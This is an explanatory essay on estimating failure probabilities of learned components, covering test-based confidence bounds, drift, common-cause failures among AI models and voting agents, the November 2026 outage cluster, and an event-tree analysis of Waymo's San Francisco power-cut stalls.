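Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true rates, and δ is the probability of a larger gap. Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. The formula then requires at least 26,393 independent samples, and halving ε would quadruple that number. Pai calls this figure pessimistic because methods that assume more about the data can work with fewer samples.

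The analysis assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in the scene resembles the sign. It also leaves out false alarms, and Pai says the requirements are too optimistic until false alarms are included.

### Twelve images of one sign

At the permitted miss rate of p = 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability (7 or more misses) of about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. Pai's paper does not report this figure. If all 12 images succeed or fail together, the probability rises to 1 in 10, or 500 times the budget.

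A little dependence between misses can make failure much more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that on 1 approach in 100 the sun is behind the sign and the network misses the sign in 90% of the images. On all other approaches it misses the sign in slightly over 9% of the images. The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the network meets the per-image requirement, but it fails to confirm the sign on about 1 approach in 100, which is 50 times the budget.

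The images are probably far from independent. Pai's parameters include a taxiing speed of 30 knots, a detection distance of at most 85 metres, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. At these values, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images, which is too short for glare to clear. For the same reason, 12 images from one approach may count as little more than one sample towards the 26,393.

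Pai concedes that the images are correlated, and that the network's outputs must be too because it has no memory or randomness. Pai replies that the independence assumption may be used to set the requirements but not to verify them. Engineers must test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences against requirements that include the original limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

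That reply is sound as long as somebody runs the test on the whole approach, because the per-image figure cannot replace it. The network in the example with the sun meets the per-image target but exceeds the budget. Conversely, a network that always misses the first three images, when the sign is small and far away, but detects the sign in the other nine has a miss rate of 0.25 and always confirms the sign. A miss rate of 0.1 is a reasonable target for the people training the network, but it is weak evidence that the aircraft will get its warning.

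### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a component passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A component with a higher failure probability would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper confidence bound.

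In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs, and revised each attempt using the results of an automatic check. All 604 cases eventually passed, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.5%. That bound applies only to cases like those tested, with the same mixture of four models.

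The rule also gives the time needed to check a fault tree's probabilities directly. The control-room rows are based on the invented figures from the earlier tree and one test per evening.

| Claim | Failure probability | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecasting model | 1 in 100 | 300 evenings (10 months) |
| Weather feed | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 evenings (8 years) |
| Sign detector | 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 approaches |
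| Control room sheds load | 2.2 in a million | 1.4 million evenings (3,700 years) |

Testing the sign detector on 15,000 approaches takes 180,000 images, but it requires no assumption about how the images in an approach depend on one another. The last row shows why engineers want fault trees. Nobody can test the control room for 3,700 years, but engineers can use a tree to calculate the control room's figure from those of components they can test, provided that the components fail independently or the tree includes whatever links them.

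If some tests fail, the same reasoning gives the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which there would be a 5% probability of seeing that many failures or fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound for learned control policies and gives a maximum failure probability of 0.05 as an example. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit takes 59 runs without a failure, or 93 if one fails. The certificate applies at the noise levels the testers chose.

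### When the inputs change

All these bounds assume that the tests resemble real use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) identifies this as a central assumption of such testing, and also notes that the testing needs many samples. When the assumption stops holding, the failure probability can change even though the model has not changed and the old test results are still correct. In the illustrative control room, if heatwave evenings rise from 0.7% to 3% of the total, at the expense of ordinary ones, the formula gives an increase in the main model's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.033.

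Engineers call such a change in the inputs drift. Pai recommends describing the intended operating conditions carefully and stating how long the inputs should remain stable. Butler and Finelli warn that a failure probability that varies over time requires even more testing than a constant one, because the tester has to estimate it separately for each period. If the control room's staff know the model's error rate on each kind of evening, they can recalculate the sum with the new shares, but this does not help with a kind of evening that was absent from the tests.

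Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software in general. The reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Mechanical engineers can often build a part to withstand more stress than it will meet and then trust it under normal loads, because its behaviour usually changes gradually with the load. Engineers can't rely on this with software, whose failures tend to come from particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of any one stress.

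For compound failures, drift is less of a worry than conditions that put everything under strain at once. Such conditions are rare in the training data and in any test that represents ordinary use. Suppose a new forecasting model is right on all 1,000 representative evenings in a test. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 0.3%. But only about 7 of those evenings were in heatwaves, and with 7 successes out of 7, the upper bound for heatwaves is 35% (calculated exactly, because the approximation 3/n is too rough for so few tests).

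If the reserve is also short on half of all heatwave evenings, the short reserve and the old model's error coincide on at least 35 evenings in 10,000. Multiplying their overall probabilities gives 2 in 10,000. For this cut set, the analyst needs a separate failure probability for heatwaves and enough heatwave data to estimate it. That probably means collecting data on heatwave evenings deliberately rather than relying on a random sample.

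### Very small probabilities

Some systems must meet far stricter targets than an advisory warning to pilots. The most commonly quoted target, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is fewer than 1 catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many systems on board.

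Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a figure. A system that fails on 1 in a billion 10-hour missions runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Fixing errors as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took failure data from an experimental program and extended the trend to a target failure probability of 1 in a billion. They projected that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after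 130 failures it was 70 times. The frequent errors appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Retraining a learned model to correct one error can also change its answers to other inputs, so its earlier successes become weaker evidence of its reliability.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that run seldom and that engineers can test quickly. If a program runs once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 1.3 years. A grid's demand forecaster has too few real cases for this, though it seems to fit the exception and a learned model needs little computing time to test. The schedule requires over 400 million test inputs, each with a known right answer, and no grid has records of that many evenings.

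Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer with no initial opinion who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failure should put the probability that it survives another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who claims a median time to failure of a million hours from a 1,000-hour test must practically have believed that figure beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good development process, a record of similar products or mathematical proof could justify such a belief, and concluded that they help but are not sufficient.

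Designers can respond by relying less on the learned component. The sign detector's target failure probability is testable only because the pilots remain the main safeguard. If the detector were the only safeguard, its allowed failure probability would be far lower, and testing it would require correspondingly more approaches.

### Newer bounds for learned components

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine how much an assessor's prior confidence can add to limited test evidence. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the result for the most sceptical opinion consistent with them. In one scenario, an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle's safety monitor makes no more than about 1 error in 9 billion classifications, and wants to be 95% confident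 that the error rate is within some looser bound b. Their formula implies that this takes roughly 0.75/b classifications without an error, when b is much larger than the 1-in-9-billion design target. The classical rule requires 3/b, so even this strong prior belief reduces the testing by only three-quarters.

Salako and Muhammad's main result is that, after an error, records that omit its type can support a claim that fuller records would not, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious. They call such conclusions "dangerously optimistic". The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. An assessor who knows only that one error occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes, but one who also knows its type may never regain it, because the stated beliefs allow that a good monitor might never make that type of error. Stating a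 minimum rate for each type avoids this problem. Salako and Muhammad also describe the independence of successive classifications as "only approximate, at best".

Ray and Thakkar's *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reduces the sampling needed by first proving that some inputs are safe. In their example, a program can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of real use. An automated proof shows that the other 99.43% are safe, so testing concentrates on the remainder, where each sample is 176 times as informative. On programs with rare failures in a few input regions, their tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. The tool works on deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and simple arithmetic, so it is still far from handling an image-recognition network.

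A third approach estimates the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt a method that ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. Unlike the 3/n bound, which assumes that the tester fixed n in advance, their upper bound on this chance stays valid if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, their method gave tighter bounds than the standard species estimate, even the version that allows only one look at the data. They extend the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use, if the developer knows how the two differ.

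## When supposedly separate components fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail. The control room's fault tree includes one such cause, the weather feed used by both forecasting models, and otherwise assumes the models fail independently. Testing each model separately cannot justify that assumption, so analysts look for shared causes and make an allowance for the ones they miss.

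### What separate models share

Two forecasting models from different vendors can fail at once because of something they share. They may have learned from the same public records, or both be versions of one base model, a large model that one developer trains on general data and others adjust for particular tasks. They may also read the same data feed, run in the same cloud data centre, install the same update on the same night, or follow the same written definition of "demand".

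A shared update can stop computers outright. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world. It affected less than 1% of Windows machines, according to Business Standard, but many organisations depended on them. A backup computer does not protect against a faulty update if it installs the same one.

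Shared training data has a less visible effect, because the models keep running but make similar errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured this for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler. They trained several kinds of model on the same California house prices, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated. Three of the models had errors strongly correlated with one another (defined in the paper as a coefficient above 0.7). In another test, they trained eight models of one kind and withheld a different input from each, but the errors were still moderately to strongly correlated.

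Different designs helped more with images, where networks designed for image recognition made errors that were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. The researchers kept the training sets small and did not try to make the models accurate, so the exact correlations may not apply to carefully built systems. For house prices, they also measured correlation across errors of all sizes, while control room operators mainly need to know whether their two forecasts make their largest errors at the same time.

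### Naming the cause or covering it with a number

An analyst who knows of a shared cause and has some idea of its probability can put it in the tree as its own basic event, like the corrupt weather feed. Engineers can then work on preventing it.

For causes that nobody has listed, engineers add a parameter. The simplest is the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable all the similar components together. If each of two components fails with probability Q, the shared causes contribute βQ and each component's own faults contribute (1 − β)Q. Both components fail if a shared cause occurs or if both have faults of their own:

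P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

Each forecasting model in the illustrative control room fails on 1 evening in 100. With an invented β of 0.1, the probability that both fail on the same evening rises from 1 in 10,000 under independence to 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. Shared causes account for over 90% of this probability, so making the models' own faults rarer would barely lower it. The estimate for load shedding rises from about once in 1,200 years to about once in 660 years.

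An analyst who uses both methods can easily count a cause twice. Suppose that both forecasts were too low on 21 of 10,000 recorded evenings, and that the weather feed was corrupt on 10 of those 21. The feed is already in the tree, so β should cover only the other 11. If the analyst calculates β from all 21 and also keeps the feed as a basic event, the tree will predict 31 such evenings instead of 21. Each model's own failure probability should likewise exclude evenings when a sound model received bad data.

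### Models with more parameters

Under the beta factor model, a shared cause is assumed to disable every component in the group. That makes no difference with two forecasts, but with three, a shared cause might disable only two. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. β is the fraction of a component's failure probability Q that it shares with at least one other component, and γ (gamma) is the fraction of that shared part that involves at least two others. For three components, the probability that one cause disables all three is βγQ, and the probability that it disables only a particular pair is β(1 − γ)Q/2.

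This can change which design looks better. The following figures are for three illustrative forecasts with Q = 0.01, in failures per 10,000 evenings:

| Rule for planning | Independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the highest forecast (fails if all three are too low) | 0.01 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| Use the middle forecast (fails if at least two are too low) | 3.0 | 12.4 | 14.9 |

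With the beta factor alone, adding a third model and using the highest forecast lowers the failure probability by only 7%, from 10.8 to 10.0 in 10,000. If half of the shared failures spare one model, adding the third model lowers it by much more. In this case, the beta factor overstates the probability of failure when using the highest forecast and understates it when using the middle one.

The alpha factor model describes the same thing with quantities that are easier to count. α_k is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components of the group fail. Suppose a group of three components has 100 failure events, of which 95 involve one failed component, 3 involve two and 2 involve all three. Then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.02. The events include 107 component failures, 12 of them shared, so β is 12/107, or about 0.11. Of those 12 shared failures, 6 occurred in events that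 disabled all three components, so γ is 0.5.

The data for these models come mostly from nuclear plants, where operators have recorded failures of pumps, valves and generators for decades and analysts can pool the records of many similar plants. No comparable body of data seems to exist for learned components. A pump of a given design stays much the same for years, but a developer may retrain a forecasting model every month, and two companies' models may have little in common.

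A control room could estimate β by running both of its models on past evenings. But if they fail together on 1 evening in 925, ten years of records would include about four joint failures. Tests that run many models on the same inputs can partly substitute for such records. Most of these tests concern computer programs, and the approach is much older than language models. When failures are rare, β is close to the correlation between two components' yes-or-no failure records. That correlation is 0.099 in the example with β = 0.1.

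### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus describe the design of that experiment, which they repeated with AI systems.

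Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, with no communication between the universities. The program took radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on another million, counting a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program. Versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis attributed most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

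Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so programmers who never speak to one another still fail in the same places. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. One version's failure probability is the average of θ(x) over all inputs, written E[θ]. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so

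P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and is never negative. Two versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

The same applies to forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that unusual weather on 1 evening in 100 gives each of two models a 50% chance of failing, and that the chance on other evenings is about 0.5%. Each model still fails on about 1 evening in 100. But both fail on about 1 evening in 400, which is 25 times as often as if their failures were independent, even though neither model affects the other and nothing they share has broken. Adding a third model of the same kind would halve the chance that all of them fail. A calculation using the beta factor would show almost no benefit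 from the third model, so the beta factor describes partly shared difficulty poorly.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions produced by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This supports pairing a learned forecast in a control room with one that uses a different method, such as a simple temperature-based rule, even if the second forecast is somewhat less accurate.

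### Voting among programs written by language models

N-version programming was expensive because it required several teams. Language models can write many versions cheaply, so the remaining question is whether those versions fail independently.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. A program or a voting group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Reliability averaged 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

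The groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and the groups of five achieved 0.44. Independent failures would have raised the reliability of five programs to roughly 0.95. When one language model wrote all the versions, the fractions fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Using a single programming language lowered both to 0.37, and using a single style of prompt made little difference. Asking a different model is therefore a better way to get a second opinion than rewording the question.

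Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On these, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicted, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. The prediction assumes that all tests of a given type are equally hard, so some of the overlap comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The overlap limits the value of voting, even though it does not show that the models copied each other's mistakes.

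Differences in output can also hide a shared fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of them made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Comparing only the test results would have made these programs seem more diverse than they were.

No group beat the best single model. Programs from GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, and the most reliable pair of models reached 0.97. The study did not include the largest frontier models. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models may work better in groups, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

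Ron and colleagues obtained a more favourable result when they repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can run and revise their own code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. But voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures.

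The averages can mislead because the versions varied so widely. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, while one failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures. Two sound versions can always outvote that one. Most of the remaining failures came from versions that made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

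When two such versions were in a group, voting did not help. Groups that failed at least once failed on about 416 inputs on average, and the worst failed on 419. If two versions each failed on 419 inputs in a million and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input about once in 6 million inputs. Of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 56 had no positive correlation. The beta factor was therefore close to 1 for over half of these pairs and zero for about a quarter, so an average would describe few of them.

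The two studies' findings are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In both, voting corrected mistakes that one version made alone but preserved mistakes that most of a group shared. Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the best single model before using a group, and in the coding-agent experiment any of the 27 perfect versions would have done as well as a vote. But the researchers could identify those versions only because they had a reference program to check the answers. Without such a reference, voting is useful protection against choosing a bad version. It is uncertain how much protection it gives, because Ron and colleagues studied only one specification and generated one version for each combination of agent system, model and language.

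### Shared evidence and shared definitions

Even models with entirely different weaknesses can fail together if they receive the same bad information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, consider AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems. In one example, the agents must decide whether to delete a copy of a database that is still handling three queries, but a faulty monitoring report gives the number as zero. If all the agents rely on that report, they may all approve the deletion.

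He and Yu measure the protection that voting provides by the smallest number of underlying faults that can reach enough voters to approve an action. In a fault tree that includes shared causes, this is the size of the smallest cut set. If five agents all read the same report, the number is 1, whichever models they use. They prove that adding voters cannot increase it if the number of votes required stays the same. To increase it, a designer has to give the voters separate sources of evidence or require more votes, and requiring more votes does not help if all the voters use one source.

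Their simulation has three voters, two of whom must approve an action. When the voters shared one faulty source, the group approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of trials if the voters were copies of one model and 96.8% if they had different model labels. With separate sources, it did so in 6.7% of trials. The simulation used no real language models, so these results follow from assumptions that He and Yu programmed in. They wrote 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them. The theorem is sound for the faults the designer has listed, but an unlisted shared source would make the protection look better than it is.

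A shared definition can be harder to notice than a shared feed. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, reports a failure in his own software for comparing two public catalogues of objects in orbit. The software calculated each of seven published counts twice, by different methods in different languages, and could finish only if the two results matched. All seven matched, but three were wrong. One of the three was the number of objects listed as still in orbit by one catalogue and as no longer in orbit by the other. Both methods gave 932, but a later check against the objects' histories gave 220.

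Both methods had imported the same list of status codes and treated every code outside the list as "still in orbit". One of the missing codes meant a spacecraft had docked with another. The catalogue's record for Gemini 8, for example, ends at its docking, so the software counted it as still in orbit and reported a conflict with the other catalogue, which recorded its landing. Rovai corrected the list after reading the catalogue's documentation and got 261. That was also wrong, because he had treated exploded objects as gone although their records continued under a later entry.

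He then gave three language models the faulty code and asked them for a second method. In some trials, he said that it should be independent or forbade shared code. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 returned 932. When the request included the catalogue's own definitions, 29 of 30 programs still gave the wrong count. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the error, by stopping when it met unclassified codes. All the models came from one family and worked on one task, so the experiment does not give a general failure rate. Still, it suggests checking any two supposedly independent calculations by listing the definitions and data files they share and comparing each with its original source.

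### The outages of November 2026

Within six days in November 2026, several large American organisations suffered serious computer failures. They raised in public the question that an analyst asks about two failed forecasts, whether the failures had a shared cause or merely coincided. According to L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* and HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*, the organisations gave these explanations in the first days:

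| Date | Organisation | First explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect overwhelmed its servers under certain loads |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new router triggered a data overload |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage, cause unspecified |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
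| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Degraded service during scheduled maintenance |

Officials denied that an attacker was responsible. Waldvogel (2026) reports in *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of a connection. The organisations also denied or played down any role for AI. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool was not to blame.

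Others doubted that the timing was chance. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the L.A. Times that so many failures at once were "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared cause, such as a vendor, an update or AI. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the events were "not a coincidence". Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out.

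Senator Mark Warner proposed a shared cause that did not require an attacker. He said AI tools were finding security flaws in enormous numbers of systems, forcing organisations to fix them immediately and often all at once. Security researchers had disclosed so many flaws in the previous month, many of them found with AI, that people in the field called it "Black October". The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also blamed the outages on organisations patching and upgrading old systems. His explanation is compatible with his denial of a coordinated attack, but it is harder to reconcile with Rubio's statement that the events were unrelated, because an engineer would call such work a common cause.

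The evidence for the patching explanation varies by case. Clayton attributed the NSA outage to patches that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Apple blamed an update without saying what it was for. JPMorgan's software bug could have had many origins.

The FAA's case is the best documented, and it doesn't fit the patching explanation well. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, which flooded a backup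 copper line with signals. The flood spread through the network and disrupted 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres.

This was a compound failure, and the backup line helped spread it. L3Harris gives a somewhat different account, in which two types of router were incompatible and a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse. In both accounts, the work was part of a planned replacement of old equipment rather than an urgent security fix. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), the FAA then switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers, a sensible precaution against the same fault elsewhere. On 2 December Duffy requested an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network, so the findings may still change.

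Whether the cluster as a whole was improbable depends on how often such outages normally occur. If they are independent and happen at a constant average rate of λ per week, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k outages in a week) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!.

With λ = 1, the probability of six or more in a given week is about 0.06%. But people would have been just as struck by such a week at any other time of year, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of 52 weeks is that bad, which is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^52, or about 3%. The rates in this table are illustrative:

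| Average outages per week | Six or more in some week of the year | Eight or more in some week of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | Almost certain | 93% |

If outages average one a week, six or more in a single week would be good evidence of a shared cause. If they average two a week, chance alone would more likely than not produce such a week within a year.

The number of failures is also debatable. The L.A. Times lists six and the table of explanations above has seven, while Sellers (2026), in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, counts about eight by including the payroll company Workday. Counting smaller failures makes the cluster look more remarkable, but the base rate must then include failures of that size in all other weeks, and smaller failures are more common.

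The available data suggest the week was unusual but don't include that rate. TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan found the week was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. The outage-tracking service Downdetector received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week of the past year. But large companies have millions of customers, so a few big failures could produce that many reports. The number of services with problems was high but had been higher in a few other weeks.

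A modest shared pressure could produce such a cluster. By the same calculation, if urgent patching doubled the average from one outage a week to two, six or more in a given week would become about 28 times as likely, even if no outage caused another. Each organisation could then truthfully report its own separate bug. Testing this explanation would require a count of comparable outages from before October and records of which systems had recently received security patches.

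## Failures that depend on order and delay: event trees and simulation in transport

A fault tree shows which events must coincide to cause a failure, but some failures also depend on the order and duration of those events. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic signals, blocking roads. Waymo said that the cars could cross such junctions and that the remote staff who advise them were on duty, but that too many cars sent requests at once and some answers came late.

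### The power cut as an event tree

An event tree suits this case because the failure starts with one event and passes through a few safeguards in a fixed order. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company post published three days after the power cut, describes the safeguards. A car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer.

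In the tree below, a car reaches a dark signal. The probabilities are invented, and an answer counts as late if it takes more than two minutes.

| Asks for confirmation? | Answer in time? | Blocks the road? | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (0.8) | – | – | Drives on | 0.8 |
| Yes (0.2) | Yes (0.99) | – | Drives on | 0.198 |
| Yes (0.2) | No (0.01) | No (0.5) | Waits out of the way | 0.001 |
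| Yes (0.2) | No (0.01) | Yes (0.5) | Blocks the road | 0.001 |

The probability of each path is the product of its branch probabilities, and the four paths add up to 1. Each branch probability is conditional on the branches before it, so 0.01 is the share of cars requesting an answer that receive it late. If 9,000 cars reach dark signals during a power cut, the expected number of blocked roads is nine.

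The causes of a late answer belong in a separate fault tree with "the answer is late" as its top event. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Smith suggested several possible causes, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, the cars might have rejected everything the remote staff recommended, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than the staff could handle. An analyst would add understaffing and join all these causes with an OR gate.

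Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts first suspected the wireless network. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact when the cellular network failed. Waymo blames the number of requests. A complete loss of contact is hard to reconcile with many incoming requests, but a partial loss could have made the delays worse.

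### What happened that evening

The most detailed figures come from Waymo's responses to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service. Waymo (2026) says that some signals were dark by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. In its filing, Waymo does not explain why requests surged so late in the day, though nightfall and evening traffic may have contributed.

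Waymo reported in its post that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the filing, 829 cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and there were 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to move it. Some of the stops were in ordinary congestion rather than at dark signals, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate for dark signals.

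The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a city hearing on 2 March 2026 at which officials described the effects. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which fits Waymo's percentage. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The summary also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so the larger figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

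The next safeguard was a phone line that police and firefighters could call to have a car moved. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the line, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line. One overload had therefore weakened two safeguards that an event tree would normally show as separate branches.

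### Why the cars were no longer independent

On a normal day, delays in answering different cars are nearly independent. In a power cut, the cars are in the same queue, and each request lengthens the wait for those behind it. In an invented example, 300 cars a minute reach dark signals and one in five asks remote staff for confirmation. The staff receive 60 requests a minute but can clear only 40.

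The backlog grows by 20 a minute. After t minutes, 20t requests are waiting, and a new request has to wait for the staff to clear them:

wait = 20t / 40 = t/2 minutes.

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes. Every request that arrives after the first four minutes takes more than two minutes to answer, so 1,560 of the 1,800 requests in the half hour, or 87%, are late. The event tree used a 1% rate, which predicted 18 late answers. If half of the late answers leave a car blocking the road, there are 780 blockages instead of nine.

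No worker or car has to malfunction for this to happen. The calculation overstates the queue during a long power cut. The queue would eventually level off, because waiting cars cannot drive to another junction and ask again. However, a blocked road can lengthen the queue by trapping more cars, which then ask for help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco.

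Response times on ordinary days would give little warning of saturation. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and the whole team acts as one worker who clears an average of 40 a minute. The average wait before work on a request starts is then λ/(40 × (40 − λ)) minutes, where λ is the number of requests a minute. This wait is 1.5 seconds at 20 requests a minute, 14 seconds at 36 and 59 seconds at 39. At 40 or more, the formula no longer applies because the queue has no stable average length. A company that had never seen more than 30 requests a minute could have years of excellent response times and still be close to saturation.

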